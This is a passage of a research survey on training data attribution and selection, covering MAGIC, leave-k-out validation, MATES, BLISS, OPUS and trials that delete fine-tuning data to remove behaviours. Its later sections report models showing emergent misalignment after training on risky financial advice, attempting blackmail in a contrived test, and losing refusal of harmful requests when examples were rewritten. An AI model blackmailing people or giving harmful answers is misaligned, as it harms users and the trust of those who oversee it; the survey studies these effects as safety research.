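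In-run scores record what a text contributed when the model trained on it, so they don't estimate the effect of removing it. Suppose two documents teach the same fact, and the model trains on them a thousand steps apart. The earlier one gets nearly all the credit, because the loss has little left to fall by the time the model reaches the later one. Yet both have a removal score of zero, because if either were removed, the model would still learn the fact from the other.

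### Differentiating through the whole run

*MAGIC* (Ilyas and Engstrom, 2025) calculates the exact slope of the evaluation loss with respect to the data weights. It treats the whole training run as one function of those weights and applies the chain rule to all of it.

The program first trains the model, recording the order of the texts and saving the model's state at some of the steps. It then computes the gradient of the evaluation loss with respect to the final weights and works backward through training one step at a time. At each step, it restores the model as it was and calculates how a small change in each text's data weight would have changed the final loss through that update. It then carries the gradient back to the state before the update, including the optimizer's running averages. A text's score is the sum of its contributions from every step in which it appeared.

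Saving the state at every step would take too much disk space, so the program recomputes most states from the saved ones. Quirke and colleagues describe a variant that saves a number of states proportional to the square root of the number of steps. For a run like Speck and Shepard's, that would be on the order of a hundred states.

Ilyas and Engstrom estimate that this takes three to five times as much compute as training the model. For Speck and Shepard's model, that would be 29 to 49 hours, compared with about 140,000 years for removing every sentence in turn and retraining each time.

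One backward pass scores every training text, but for only one measurement, which is enough for a developer who prunes by the average loss on an evaluation set. Methods that need a separate score for each evaluation example, such as NASH, would take one pass per example. Chen, Golubovic and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation*, reduce the number of passes by running them on weighted combinations of examples and estimating the individual scores from the results.

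Although the slope is exact, the prediction is still an approximation. MAGIC predicts the effect of deleting a group of texts by adding up their slopes, so it misses any curve in the effect as a text's data weight drops from 1 to 0, and any interaction between the texts.

### Checking the estimates by retraining

The effect of removing one text is often too small to measure reliably, so researchers usually test these estimates by removing groups. In a leave-k-out test, they choose many random groups of k texts. For each group, they add up the estimated scores to predict how much the loss will change, then retrain without the group and measure the change. The linear datamodeling score, or LDS, is the rank correlation between the predicted and measured changes. Researchers usually calculate it separately for each evaluation example and average the results.

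Ilyas and Engstrom tested MAGIC by removing random groups containing 1 percent of the training data. They compared it with two existing methods, EK-FAC and TRAK, the second of which treats the model as linear around its final weights and compresses gradients at random. For an image classifier trained on CIFAR-10, MAGIC's predictions had an LDS of 0.96, compared with about 0.25 for the existing methods. For Gemma-2B, a language model fine-tuned on instructions, MAGIC scored 0.97 and the existing methods did no better than guessing. MAGIC also predicted the size of the changes well, while the existing methods' predictions were of the wrong order of magnitude.

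Quirke and colleagues repeated one of the language-model tests with their own software. They fine-tuned GPT-2 on WikiText, retrained it 400 times on reduced data, and averaged the results over 50 evaluation texts:

| Method | Information it uses | LDS |
|---|---|---|
| MAGIC | Every step of the run | 0.983 |
| SOURCE | A few segments of the run, with constant curvature and gradients in each | 0.387 |
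| EK-FAC | The final model | 0.257 |
| TrackStar | The final model, with compressed gradients | 0.184 |

According to the documentation for Bergson, the library they used, MAGIC takes as much computation as three to five training runs and reaches correlations above 0.9 in well-behaved settings. EK-FAC and TrackStar take about one to two runs and reach roughly 0.1 to 0.5. For a single evaluation example, MAGIC can take less computation than the baselines. Ilyas and Engstrom found the baselines 20 to 100 times slower on CIFAR-10, because they need a large fixed amount of computation no matter how many examples the user wants to study.

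Chen and colleagues show that if the effects of texts add up, the correlation for random groups equals the correlation between the estimated and true effects of individual texts. The estimates would then account for about 6 percent of the variation in individual effects at a correlation of 0.25, and 94 percent at 0.97.

The check takes much more compute than calculating the scores. Four hundred retraining runs are practical for a small fine-tuning job but not for pretraining a large language model. A developer who applies MAGIC to a large run therefore has to assume that its accuracy on smaller runs carries over.

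### Training from scratch

MAGIC may not work for every training run. It needs training to be smooth, meaning that doubling a small change in a data weight roughly doubles its effect on the final loss. Ilyas and Engstrom acknowledge that many standard training recipes aren't smooth. They adjusted the optimizer in their language-model tests, which also started from pretrained models. They suggest that a few hundred steps of ordinary training are enough to make the rest of a run smooth, but MAGIC then can't score the texts used in those steps.

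*MathaMAGICal* (Lee, Pokhrel and colleagues, 2026) tested the method on models trained from scratch on a mixture of web text and arithmetic. In a model with 86 million weights trained for 30,518 steps, the gradient grew by 0.4 to 0.5 percent at each backward step. Over the whole run, that rate multiplies the gradient by more than 10⁵⁰, which is too large for ordinary 32-bit numbers. Nearly 45 percent of the training blocks got no usable score.

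Capping the gradient during the backward pass gave every block a score, but the scores didn't predict the results of retraining. The LDS was 0.22 with one seed and 0.17 with another, each based on only 12 retraining runs, and neither was distinguishable from zero. Stronger damping in the optimizer stopped the model from learning the arithmetic.

MAGIC worked well over short stretches of the same kind of training. Lee and colleagues started from saved checkpoints of a model with 152 million weights and scored only the next 100 steps. The typical LDS was at least 0.99 in three of the four stretches they tried and at least 0.86 in the other. In one test of the smaller model, the LDS fell to −0.08 when they extended the stretch to 400 steps, though that test also used smaller batches. MAGIC works for fine-tuning and for short parts of pretraining, but nobody has shown that it can score an entire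 corpus from the first step.

### Scores for a model that nobody has trained yet

Ilyas and Engstrom designed MAGIC to explain one particular model. They fix the starting weights and the data order, so the retrained models in their tests differ from the original only in the missing data. This removes the seed noise that makes ordinary removal scores hard to measure. But a developer who prunes a corpus will train a new model on what remains, usually with a new data order and often with different starting weights.

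Scores from one run may be useless for another. Lee and colleagues scored the same blocks of text in runs with different seeds, batch sizes or optimizers, and the correlations between the rankings ranged from −0.01 to +0.09. Patterns across broad types of text were more stable. For instance, worked examples and simple arithmetic facts had unusually large effects in every run, both helpful and harmful.

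Ilyas and Engstrom reply that a developer can average the scores over several seeds. If the scores for each seed are accurate, their average is a good estimate of the expected effect of removal, so a method that works well for single models also works well for new ones. Mlodozeniec and colleagues found some support for this on a small network that predicted the strength of concrete. They differentiated through runs with many seeds to predict the outcomes after removing part of the data. The predictions were closer to the retrained models than the original models were.

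The reply is correct in principle, but averaging could take a lot of computation. If scores from two seeds correlate at 0.09, the standard formula for averaging noisy measurements implies that about 43 seeds are needed for a correlation of 0.9 with the average over all possible seeds. If each seed takes as much computation as three to five training runs, the total is equivalent to between 130 and 215 runs. That is still far fewer than one run per sentence, and the number doesn't grow with the size of the corpus. But if the true correlation between seeds is zero, as the lower end of Lee and colleagues' range would suggest, averaging can't help.

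### Random groups and chosen groups

Leave-k-out tests usually remove texts at random, whereas pruning removes the texts with the lowest scores. Estimation errors that hardly matter for a random group can be serious when the texts are selected by score.

A method can do very well in tests that remove random groups and still recommend deletions that make the model worse. This can happen when the corpus contains copies of a sentence. A test that removes a random 1 percent of the corpus has about a one in 10,000 chance of removing both copies of a particular sentence, whereas deleting by score nearly always removes both or neither, because their scores are similar. In the unigram example with two copies of a sentence, the slope predicts that deleting both will change the loss by −0.0040 nats, an improvement, but the true change is +0.0002.

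In Ilyas and Engstrom's tests, MAGIC's accuracy fell as the share of training data removed rose from 1 to 20 percent, because larger deletions take the model further from the point where MAGIC measured the slope. Deleting low-scoring texts probably moves the model further than deleting a random group of the same size, because their effects mostly push the model in the same direction, while the effects of helpful and harmful texts in a random group partly cancel.

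Even exact leave-one-out scores can fail to predict the effect of removing several examples together. *Adapting and Evaluating Influence-Estimation Methods for Gradient-Boosted Decision Trees* (2022) reports a test in which experimenters deleted examples in order of their true leave-one-out effects. The top example was the most influential on its own, but deleting the top two changed the loss less, on average, than deleting only the first.

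Lee and colleagues found a larger mismatch in their arithmetic experiment. Worked examples had an average score near zero because their large helpful and harmful effects cancelled out. When the researchers removed these examples over eight passes of training, an eighth of the data in all, the model solved none of 200 test problems. It solved 148 when they removed the same amount of data at random. The scores came from a stretch of only 100 steps, so they were not meant to predict such a large change, but a developer who added them up would have concluded that the worked examples could be removed without harm.

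*Better Training Data Attribution via Better Inverse Hessian-Vector Products* (2025) describes a direct test of chosen groups, in which experimenters delete the top and bottom 10 percent of the ranking and compare the retrained models with models that lost random examples. Quirke and colleagues tried a version of this with MAGIC, fine-tuning a model with 7 billion weights on 130 million tokens, mostly about biology. Removing the most helpful 10 percent of tokens raised the evaluation loss by 0.062 nats, while removing a random 10 percent raised it by 0.003, so the scores were useful for finding text that the model needed. Pruning instead requires finding text that the model can do without, at the other end of the ranking.

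## Pretraining trials: scoring text and training on what is kept

In a pruning trial, the experimenter scores a corpus, trains a model on the best-scoring part, and compares it with a model trained on the same amount of randomly chosen text. The trial only checks whether the deletion was worth making, whereas a leave-k-out test checks whether scores predict the effect of a deletion. Two runs are enough for a rough answer, so such trials are practical even in pretraining.

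### Early pruning trials

Tan, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Data Pruning via Moving-one-Sample-out*, built a pruning method for image classifiers directly on the leave-one-out idea. Their score for a training image z is

M(z) = R(trained without z) − R(trained on everything)

where R is the model's average loss on all the other training images. A positive score means that the image helps, as with the removal score. But there is no separate evaluation set, and this has an odd consequence. If training always reached the lowest possible loss, no score could be positive, because the model trained only on the other images would already have the lowest possible loss on them. Positive scores can appear only because real training falls short of that minimum.

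Tan and colleagues estimated that exact scores for ImageNet could take more than 45 years to compute on one graphics processor. Their shortcut is to train a single network and, at ten randomly chosen steps, take the dot product of each image's gradient with the average gradient of the rest. An image gets a high score if its gradient usually agrees with that average. Duplicates have exact scores near zero, but the shortcut can give both copies high scores if their gradients are typical.

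The method beat earlier ones on two small image collections when Tan and colleagues deleted 70 or 80 percent of the images. Some of the earlier methods did worse than random deletion.

In the same year, Marion, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *When Less is More*, ranked 7.6 billion tokens of filtered web text by three scores. The first was the perplexity that an existing model gave each sequence. The second, EL2N, measures the size of a model's prediction errors early in training. The third, the memorization score, is the share of 32 tokens that a model reproduces exactly after reading the 32 before them. They then trained language models with 124 million weights on between 10 and 70 percent of the text, taken from the top, middle or bottom of each ranking.

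Training on the half of the corpus with middling perplexity worked best. It lowered perplexity on held-out web text by 0.97 percent, or about 0.01 nats, compared with training on everything. Pruning by EL2N or memorization scores did about as well as random deletion. Pruning by perplexity had a similar advantage over random deletion in models with 1.5 billion weights.

Marion and colleagues conclude that perplexity, a simple score, beat scores that take more computation, but their best perplexity scores also took a lot of computation because they came from a model with 52 billion weights. Reading a token without computing gradients takes about two operations per weight, so scoring the corpus took about 8 × 10²⁰ operations, or 32 times as many as training one of the small models. When a model with 124 million weights supplied the perplexities, the best result was about 2 percent worse, and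 apparently no better than training on the unpruned corpus.

The trial also provides little evidence about removal scores, because none of the three scores estimates what happens when a text is left out. *Influence Scores at Scale for Efficient Language Data Sampling* (Anand, Tan and Minakova, 2023) has the same limitation. Most of the five "influence scores" it tested failed to beat random pruning without careful tuning, but these scores mainly measured how difficult or unstable an example was for the model, and none measured the example's effect on a separate evaluation set.

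### MATES: scoring text for the model in training

Yu, Das and Xiong (2024), in *MATES*, scored text by its measured effect on the model they were training. Their evaluation set was LAMBADA, a test of predicting a word from a long passage. The procedure has five steps:

1. Train the model on random text for 10,000 steps.
2. Take a sample of other texts. For each one, train a copy of the current model on that text for a single step, and measure how far the loss on the evaluation set falls.
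3. Fine-tune BERT-base, a small language model, to predict that fall from the text alone.
4. Use BERT to score the whole corpus, and draw a fifth of it at random, giving higher-scoring texts a better chance.
5. Train the main model on the chosen text for 10,000 steps, then go back to step 2.

If the LAMBADA loss is 3.200 before the single step and 3.198 after it, the text scores +0.002. The score measures the immediate effect of training the current model on the text, which can differ from the effect of removing the text from the corpus. For example, MATES would have recorded the early effect of Speck and Shepard's passages, but not its apparent fading by the end of training.

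BERT makes the method practical. For a model with a billion weights, each measurement took about 2.5 seconds on one processor. The whole run needed 160,000 measurements, which would take eight processors about 14 hours, compared with four days for the training itself. By step 40,000, BERT's predictions had a rank correlation of about 0.7 with the measured effects. When Yu, Das and Xiong fitted BERT only once, to a fixed checkpoint, the correlation stayed below 0.5 and the selected text produced a worse model.

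They trained models with 410 million and 1 billion weights on 25 billion tokens of C4. Average accuracy on nine tasks rose from 44.5 percent with random text to 45.8 percent with selected text in the smaller model, and from 46.4 to 47.5 percent in the larger one. The standard errors for the individual tasks imply an uncertainty of roughly 0.6 points in the difference between two averages, so the gains are about twice that. But those errors reflect only the limited number of test questions, not differences between seeds.

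In the same trial, SemDeDup, a simpler method that deletes documents with nearly the same meaning, reached 45.2 and 47.1 percent with slightly less total compute than MATES. It achieved more than half of MATES's improvement over random text, and the remaining gap is within the uncertainty.

Individual scores changed a great deal during training. Yu, Das and Xiong ranked 80,000 texts at several checkpoints of the larger model. A passage about an American football game ranked second at step 20,000 but below 22,000th by step 30,000. They take such changes as evidence that the most useful kind of text shifts, from stories early on to facts and then academic text. A few examples from the top of the list can't distinguish such a shift from noise, because the top entry in any noisy ranking tends to fall when someone repeats the measurement.

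### Group-MATES: scoring texts in relation to each other

MATES adds up the effects of single texts, but the effect of a group often differs from that sum. In *Data-Efficient Pretraining with Group-Level Data Influence Modeling*, Yu, Peng and colleagues (2025) found that the best set chosen by individual effects diverged from the best set chosen by group effects after about a hundred texts, fewer than a training batch usually holds.

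Their method, Group-MATES, trains a copy of the current model on two texts in succession and measures the combined effect. A small network then learns to predict that effect as

a + α(1 − s/β) b

where a and b are the predicted effects of the two texts separately, and s is a similarity between −1 and 1 that the network calculates from the texts. The settings α and β both start at 1 and change as the network learns. At the starting values, two texts worth 0.002 each are together worth 0.002 if s is 1, 0.004 if s is 0, and 0.006 if s is −1. So the formula can represent both redundant texts and texts that help each other.

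In the measurements, a worked problem that uses the greatest common divisor was more useful alongside a formal definition of the term. Two passages on education, one stressing parents and the other teachers, were worth less together than separately. The network predicted redundancy well but often missed the strongest cases of texts being more useful together.

To select text, the program sorts the corpus into 10,000 clusters. Within each cluster, it picks texts greedily, one at a time, taking into account those it has already picked. It relies on predicted effects, so it doesn't need to retrain a model for each candidate.

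Yu, Peng and colleagues tested the method on DCLM, a standard benchmark for choosing pretraining text. The evaluation set was 128 examples from FLAN, a collection of tasks written as instructions. They also tested the FineWeb-Edu classifier, which rates how educational a page is. The figures are average accuracy on 22 tasks, rescaled so that guessing scores 0 and a perfect model scores 100.

| Selection method | 412 million weights, 32.8 billion tokens | 1.4 billion weights, 28 billion tokens |
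|---|---|---|
| Random | 21.4 | 29.5 |
| FineWeb-Edu classifier | 21.8 | 29.3 |
| MATES | 22.3 | 30.3 |
| Group-MATES | 23.5 | 30.7 |

Group-MATES beat MATES by 1.3 points with the smaller model but by only 0.4 with the larger one. About three-quarters of the lead with the smaller model came from five symbolic problem-solving tasks, and the two methods scored almost the same on those tasks with the larger model. The 0.4-point difference is weak evidence that Group-MATES is better, because the runs were not repeated.

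In a further test on the smaller model, Yu, Peng and colleagues isolated the effect of the relations by removing only the similarity term. The score fell from 23.5 to 22.7. Modelling relations therefore accounted for about a third of the gain over random text, and individual scores accounted for most of the rest.

In a short experiment of 100 training steps with five splits of the data, greedy selection using measured group effects nearly doubled the gain from selection. Measuring every group would take far too much compute in a real run, but the result suggests that better estimates of group effects could still improve selection.

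### BLISS: learning scores through a small proxy

MATES depends on BERT, which other researchers had already trained on a separate corpus, so some of MATES's gain could come from that earlier training. Hao, Yu and colleagues (2026) avoided this in *BLISS* by training every model from scratch. They also wanted scores that reflect several steps of training instead of one.

BLISS uses a proxy model, which stands in for the main model, and a score model, which gives each text a weight. Both are small, with 31 million weights when the main model has 410 million, and 160 million when it has a billion. The method solves one optimization problem inside another:

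- The inner problem is to train the proxy on the weighted text. An extra term in its loss pulls its predictions toward those of the main model, so that the two should benefit from similar text.
- The outer problem is to adjust the score model so that the proxy it produces has a lower loss on LAMBADA.

The outer step calculates the influence-function product, ∇f · H⁻¹∇ℓ, on the proxy to determine how the proxy's evaluation loss would change if a text had more weight. The weights always add up to one, so the update raises the scores of texts whose influence is above the weighted average and lowers the others. BLISS avoids inverting H by approximating H⁻¹∇f with three steps of gradient descent, which is feasible because the proxy is small.

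Hao and colleagues divided C4 into five parts and used the first for ordinary training on random text. For each later part, they trained the score model on a 0.1 percent sample, scored the whole part, and trained the main model on the top fifth. After training on 25 billion tokens, the main model's average accuracy was 45.9 percent with 410 million weights and 47.9 percent with a billion. In the same comparison, MATES reached 45.7 and 47.5 percent, and random text 44.5 and 46.4 percent.

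They then trained a 2.8-billion-weight model on the text each method had selected for the billion-weight model. After 15 billion tokens, BLISS led MATES by 49.0 to 47.6 percent. This trial had no separate run on random text, but its first round gives a sense of the noise. MATES led by 45.9 to 45.2 percent in that round, when both models had trained only on random text. That 0.7-point gap is larger than BLISS's lead over MATES at either smaller size, and half its lead at 2.8 billion weights.

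### Metagradient descent

All these methods replace exact effects with predictions. *Optimizing ML Training with Metagradient Descent* (Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues, 2025) instead differentiated through the training run, as MAGIC does, and repeatedly revised the training set.

Each example has a count of its copies in the training set. The program trains a model and uses gradients to calculate whether a small increase in each count would raise or lower the loss on a target set. It then picks a random fraction of the examples, adds a copy of each one that would lower the loss, and removes a copy of each one that would raise it. It retrains on the new set, recalculates the gradients, and repeats. The scores therefore reflect earlier deletions, unlike a ranking made once on the full corpus, and examples with a count of zero can return.

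The largest gain was on DataComp-small, a competition to select captioned images. The score rose from 0.13 without filtering to 0.22, compared with 0.18 for the previous best method. For language, Engstrom and colleagues fine-tuned Gemma-2B on instruction examples selected from a pool of about 270,000. Accuracy on BBH, a set of reasoning tasks, was 36.7 percent, compared with 35.2 percent when training on the whole pool. On MMLU, a test of general knowledge, it was 42.5 percent, compared with 41.2 percent with all the data.

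Engstrom and colleagues saw signs of overfitting, which is unsurprising when a program adjusts 270,000 counts to fit a handful of target examples. The method also takes a lot of compute. If each metagradient took as much compute as three to five training runs, as Ilyas and Engstrom estimate for MAGIC, 20 revisions would take the equivalent of 60 to 100 runs. That may be acceptable for a small fine-tuning job, but it is a poor way to save compute in pretraining, where Engstrom and colleagues did not test the method.

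### Selection at every step

Calculating scores during ordinary training keeps them current with less compute. *OPUS* (Wang, Ouyang and colleagues, 2026) scores a fresh group of candidate texts at every step and trains on only some of them. A text scores well if the update it would cause lowers the loss on a target set. *OPUS* calculates that update for the optimizer in use, such as AdamW. It then draws texts at random, favouring high scores and penalising redundancy.

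Scoring text with OPUS added only 4.7 percent to the compute. In a trial with GPT-2 XL, which has about 1.5 billion weights, OPUS raised average accuracy on ten benchmarks by 2.2 points over random selection. It also outperformed fixed quality filters, and combining it with those filters improved results further.

However, Wang, Ouyang and colleagues built the target set by searching the corpus for text resembling benchmark questions. A general quality classifier isn't built from such text, so some of the advantage over classifiers may come from the target set's similarity to the final tests.

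The following results are from pretraining trials with a random baseline. Group-MATES's gains are measured in DCLM's rescaled accuracy, so they are not directly comparable with the others.

| Method | Model weights and tokens | Evaluation set | Gain over random, in points | Extra compute for scoring |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATES | 410 million, 25 billion | LAMBADA | 1.3 | 28% |
| MATES | 1 billion, 25 billion | LAMBADA | 1.1 | 13% |
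| Group-MATES | 412 million, 32.8 billion | FLAN | 2.2 | 14% |
| Group-MATES | 1.4 billion, 28 billion | FLAN | 1.2 | 7% |
| BLISS | 410 million, 25 billion | LAMBADA | 1.4 | 27% |
| BLISS | 1 billion, 25 billion | LAMBADA | 1.5 | 11% |
| OPUS | 1.5 billion, 30 billion | Text resembling benchmarks | 2.2 | 5% |

### Do the scores earn their price?

Most of these comparisons give every method the same number of training tokens and leave out the compute used for scoring. Luo, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *When Data Selection Pays for Itself*, point out that including it can reverse the conclusion. Suppose a selected set beats a random one when both models train for 100 units of compute, but finding the selected set took 20 units. With a total budget of 100, the choice is between 80 units of training on selected text and 100 on random text.

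They also give a condition for scoring to be cheaper than training on everything. If a developer trains on a share α of the tokens, and scoring costs a share ρ of a full training run, then

ρ < 1 − α

For instance, a developer who keeps a fifth of the text can use up to four-fifths of a full run's compute on scoring. Satisfying the condition saves compute but doesn't show whether the model is good, since random selection also satisfies it.

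Methods that calculate a gradient for every text often take too much compute. *Enhancing Training Data Attribution with Representational Optimization* (2025) reports fine-tuning trials where two such methods, LESS and LoGra, selected better text than simple similarity measures, but the selection took longer than training on the full dataset. In the MATES trial at 410 million weights, LESS used nearly 39 times as much total compute as random selection and raised average accuracy by 0.1 points.

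MATES and BLISS avoid this computation by using a small network to score most of the text. Their extra compute becomes a smaller share of the total as the main model grows, because the small network needs about the same amount. Yu, Das and Xiong report that their larger model matched the final accuracy of random selection with 43.3 percent as much total compute, including scoring. The exact saving is uncertain because accuracy rises slowly late in training, so a small error in measured accuracy can look like a large difference in compute.

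Quality classifiers are a harder test, and the 2025 and 2026 comparisons are inconclusive. The DCLM trial matched training tokens but not total compute. At 1.4 billion weights, Group-MATES beat the FineWeb-Edu classifier by 1.4 points while using 7 percent more compute than random selection. Using that extra compute to train longer on the classifier's text would probably not have closed the gap, because that text was no better than random text. But the random text came from a corpus that DCLM had already cleaned with another quality classifier. The result shows that effect-based scores can improve on a filtered corpus, but it doesn't show whether they could replace the filter.

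Some quality scores also take a lot of compute. QuRating rates text with a language model trained on GPT-3.5's judgments. In the MATES trial at a billion weights, QuRating more than doubled the total compute and reached 46.9 percent, while MATES reached 47.5 percent with about half as much compute.

Better classifiers may narrow the gap. *Predictive Data Selection* (2025) presents PreSelect, which finds text on which models' losses predict their benchmark results, then trains a fast classifier to find more of it. For a model with a billion weights, PreSelect beat random selection by 5.3 points on seven tasks, and the DCLM classifier by more than 2. The corpus and tasks differed from those used for MATES, so the gain can't be compared directly with MATES's 1.1 points.

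*DATE-LM* (Jiao, Pan and colleagues, 2025) used a common procedure to compare many methods for tracing or selecting training data. No method won on every task, and simpler alternatives sometimes matched or beat methods that estimate a text's influence. The pretraining test involved only 200 steps of training on the selected text.

Classifiers are also easier to reuse. A developer can score a corpus once with a classifier and use the results for many models, whereas MATES fits its scores to one model at one stage of training. Selection takes less compute per model if the text chosen for one model also suits others, as in the 2.8-billion-weight BLISS trial, but text chosen using a small model may not suit a large one. According to *OptiSelect* (2026), most data selection for large language models still happens before training, with fixed filters and classifiers.

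Effect-based scoring is therefore worth the extra compute mainly when the scores come from a small predictor or from calculations that training already performs. Even then, nobody has shown in pretraining that these scores beat a good classifier when both methods use the same total compute.

### What a better model says about the scores

A successful trial shows that the procedure worked as a whole. MATES, for example, combines measured effects, a predictor, a random draw and regular updates. The random draw alone could matter a great deal, because it keeps the program from filling the training set with near-copies of the highest-scoring text.

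*Refreshing Less, Selecting Better* (2026) includes a fine-tuning experiment that compares two ways of selecting examples using the same influence scores. The candidates included mathematics problems from GSM8K and general instructions from Dolly. Taking the 1,000 examples with the highest scores yielded only mathematics problems, most of similar length. The model fine-tuned on them answered 26.3 percent of the GSM8K test correctly, compared with 38.9 percent after random selection. Using the scores to select from separate groups of examples beat random selection on every seed.

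The same scores would have looked worse than useless based on the first trial alone and accurate based on the second alone, so neither result shows how well they measured the value of individual examples.

The experiment also shows that single runs can be misleading. Retraining on the same selection changed GSM8K accuracy by up to 8.9 points, with a standard deviation of 4.25. In pretraining, averages over many tasks should vary much less, but competing methods often differ by less than a point.

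Selection can also succeed when most individual scores are wrong. Suppose the predictor learns only that stories help with LAMBADA and product listings don't. It would give nearly every story a similar score, including some that add nothing, and the selected text could still be better than a random sample. The predictor would then be useful for building a corpus, but its success would be no reason to trust the score of a particular story.

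The small scale of the trials also limits what can be concluded from them. In the trials of MATES, Group-MATES, BLISS and OPUS, the largest model trained from scratch had 2.8 billion weights and saw 15 billion tokens, which takes about 2.5 × 10²⁰ operations. Epoch AI estimates that Grok 4's training took about two million times as many. Wang, Ouyang and colleagues also used a model with 8 billion weights, but they were continuing the training of an existing model on scientific text. Half a billion selected tokens gave better results than all 3 billion, which is encouraging for specialised training. Choosing a general corpus for a frontier model is a much larger problem, and Yu, Das and Xiong leave open whether their method would work with trillions of tokens.

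## Trials that delete text to remove a behaviour

The pretraining trials used removal scores to improve a model's benchmark results. A developer can also use the scores to remove an unwanted behaviour, such as complying with dangerous requests. The evaluation set then consists of examples of that behaviour, and the developer deletes the highest-scoring texts instead of the lowest, because those texts do the most to help the model produce it. This looks like the easier task, since a few texts with large effects should stand out more than many with tiny ones. MAGIC's scores, for instance, were good at finding text that a model needed.

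### Seven behaviours in OLMo 3

Rosser and Lee (2026), in *Data filtering works a lot worse than you would expect*, tried this on OLMo 3 7B, an open model with public training data. They started with the model from before fine-tuning and trained it on about 25,000 examples, a 1 percent sample of the published fine-tuning set. To save compute, they kept the original weights fixed and trained only a low-rank adapter, which is a small set of extra weights.

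Rosser and Lee chose seven behaviours that became more common after fine-tuning: using bold type and other formatting, presenting both sides of a question, citing ethical frameworks, leaning liberal, favouring the Chinese government's positions, telling users that their feelings were valid, and refusing harmful requests. They wrote 100 test questions for each behaviour and had another language model grade the answers.

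They scored every training example for each behaviour in four ways:

- EK-FAC, the influence-function estimate, used gradients.
- A probe, which is a simple classifier, looked for signs of the behaviour in the model's activations (its internal numbers as it reads a text).
- An activation method checked whether fine-tuning had shifted the activations on an example in the same direction as on questions that bring out the behaviour.
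- A language-model judge read each example and rated it from −5 to 5.

They then deleted the top 10 or 25 percent, retrained, and compared the result with random deletion of the same amount. Most behaviours fell no more than they did under random deletion. Refusal was the exception, and the probe and the judge were best at finding the examples responsible for it. Deleting the examples the probe ranked highest also seemed to reduce references to ethical frameworks, but the resulting model behaved like the original on everything else too, so its fine-tuning had probably gone badly.

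The result for "your feelings are valid" is especially odd. Only about 0.2 percent of the examples, roughly 50, contained "valid" together with a word such as "feelings" or "concern". Deleting 10 percent of the examples removed about 2,500, but the model still used the phrase as often as before.

Rosser and Lee also trained the starting model on coding problems alone and, separately, on reasoning and science problems. Most of the behaviours came back, although bold type and validating feelings were weaker, but refusal did not increase. When they added the examples that the judge or the probe had ranked highest for refusal to the coding problems, refusal returned, which is good evidence that those examples teach it.

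In another test, they removed the asterisks that mark bold type in the training data, but the share of answers containing bold type did not fall. This result is surprising enough that someone should repeat the test with different questions.

### A control with a known source

If deletion fails, either the scores were wrong or no modest deletion would have worked. To check the scores, Rosser and Lee fine-tuned a model on 6,000 examples of risky financial advice mixed with 6,000 harmless chats. Training on such narrow bad advice can make a model give harmful answers on unrelated subjects, an effect called emergent misalignment. They used each scoring method to choose 6,000 examples to delete, then retrained the model.

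| Method of choosing what to delete | Risky examples left | Misaligned answers |
|---|---|---|
| No deletion | 6,000 | 18.7% |
| Random | 2,981 | 13.9% |
| EK-FAC | 1,751 | 12.2% |
| Activations | 1,942 | 6.1% |
| Probe | 1,417 | 2.7% |
| Language-model judge | 163 | 0% |
| True labels | 0 | 0% |

The judge and the probe clearly work when the bad data comes from one recognisable source. EK-FAC barely passed, with a lead over random deletion of about one standard error at 800 answers per model, so its failure on the OLMo behaviours is weak evidence about the data. EK-FAC also left fewer risky examples in the training data than the activation method did, but the model retrained on that data gave twice as many misaligned answers. Counting the bad examples a method catches is therefore a poor substitute for retraining.

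The control was also much easier than the main trial, because half its data was bad and each method could delete half. In both trials, the judge had instructions to ignore an example's topic and look for signs such as deference and uncritical acceptance. Those signs have little to do with bold type, so in the main trial the judge may have missed examples that mattered. However, the coding and asterisk tests didn't rely on any scores and point to the same conclusion.

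### Spread through the data, or learned earlier

Rosser and Lee offer two explanations. The first is that fine-tuning teaches these behaviours, but nearly every example contributes a little, so any large enough remainder still teaches them. This is the problem of redundant documents on a large scale. The second is that the model had already learned the behaviours, and fine-tuning only made it act consistently like an assistant. Before fine-tuning, OLMo 3 has a training stage of 100 billion tokens that includes instructions and worked reasoning.

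Some of their evidence favours the second explanation. The starting model gave a usable assistant's answer 14.5 percent of the time, and the fine-tuned model did so 49 percent of the time. When they began the starting model's reasoning with "Okay", or counted only its usable answers, the gap between the two models disappeared for some behaviours but remained for bold type, refusal and validating feelings.

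Fine-tuning apparently taught the model to validate feelings, but deleting text didn't remove the behaviour. Rosser and Lee repeated that trial with a version of the model from before the 100-billion-token stage. Deletion worked somewhat better on that version, so the behaviour probably persisted partly because of earlier learning. It may also have persisted because the examples that teach it are spread through the data, or because the methods missed some of them.

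The trial's small scale may exaggerate the role of earlier learning. Training an adapter on 1 percent of the data gives the model less opportunity to learn anything new than full fine-tuning does, and the published OLMo 3 gives usable answers 98 percent of the time. Deletion might work better or worse on the full model.

### Deleting a response and replacing it

Google DeepMind's *Why do naive SFT filters for safety properties fail* (SFT is supervised fine-tuning) describes a related experiment on Gemini 3 Flash. The researchers studied three traits: expressing negative emotion when a user keeps calling the model wrong, doubting that the year is 2026, and attempting blackmail in a contrived test. They fine-tuned the model on 10,000 prompts from OLMo's data. Negative emotion fell by a similar amount whichever model had written the responses. Whether the other two traits persisted depended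 on the responses. Both persisted when a newer Gemini model had written them, but not when they came from OLMo's own data.

They traced the doubts about the date mainly to 734 prompts where a response mentioned a date, and the blackmail mainly to 540 where a response involved role-play. Replacing Gemini's responses to either set with OLMo's removed the corresponding trait, but deleting the prompts had almost no effect. Replacement shows the model a different way to respond, while deletion leaves it to generalise from the remaining Gemini responses, which may contain milder versions of the trait. A removal score measures only the effect of deletion, so it would have rated these prompts as unimportant.

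In *From Reweighting to Rewriting*, Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026) found the same contrast in four open models. They used EK-FAC to pick the 2.5 percent of fine-tuning examples that most influenced whether a model declines to answer unanswerable questions. Deleting these examples or doubling their weight had weak effects, sometimes in the wrong direction. Rewriting their responses changed the behaviour as intended, and by more than rewriting random examples did.

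They repeated the experiment with refusal of harmful requests in OLMo 2 7B, scoring safety on a test called HarmBench, where higher is safer:

| What they did to the selected examples | Selected by EK-FAC | Selected at random |
|---|---|---|
| Deleted them | 0.825 | 0.806 |
| Rewrote them to discourage refusal | 0.416 | 0.631 |

The unaltered model scored 0.841. EK-FAC had found examples that could change the model's behaviour, but anyone relying on a deletion test alone would have concluded that its ranking was worthless. Rosser and Lee did reduce refusal by deleting data, but they deleted a share at least four times as large and got their best results with other scoring methods.

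### Cases where deletion helped

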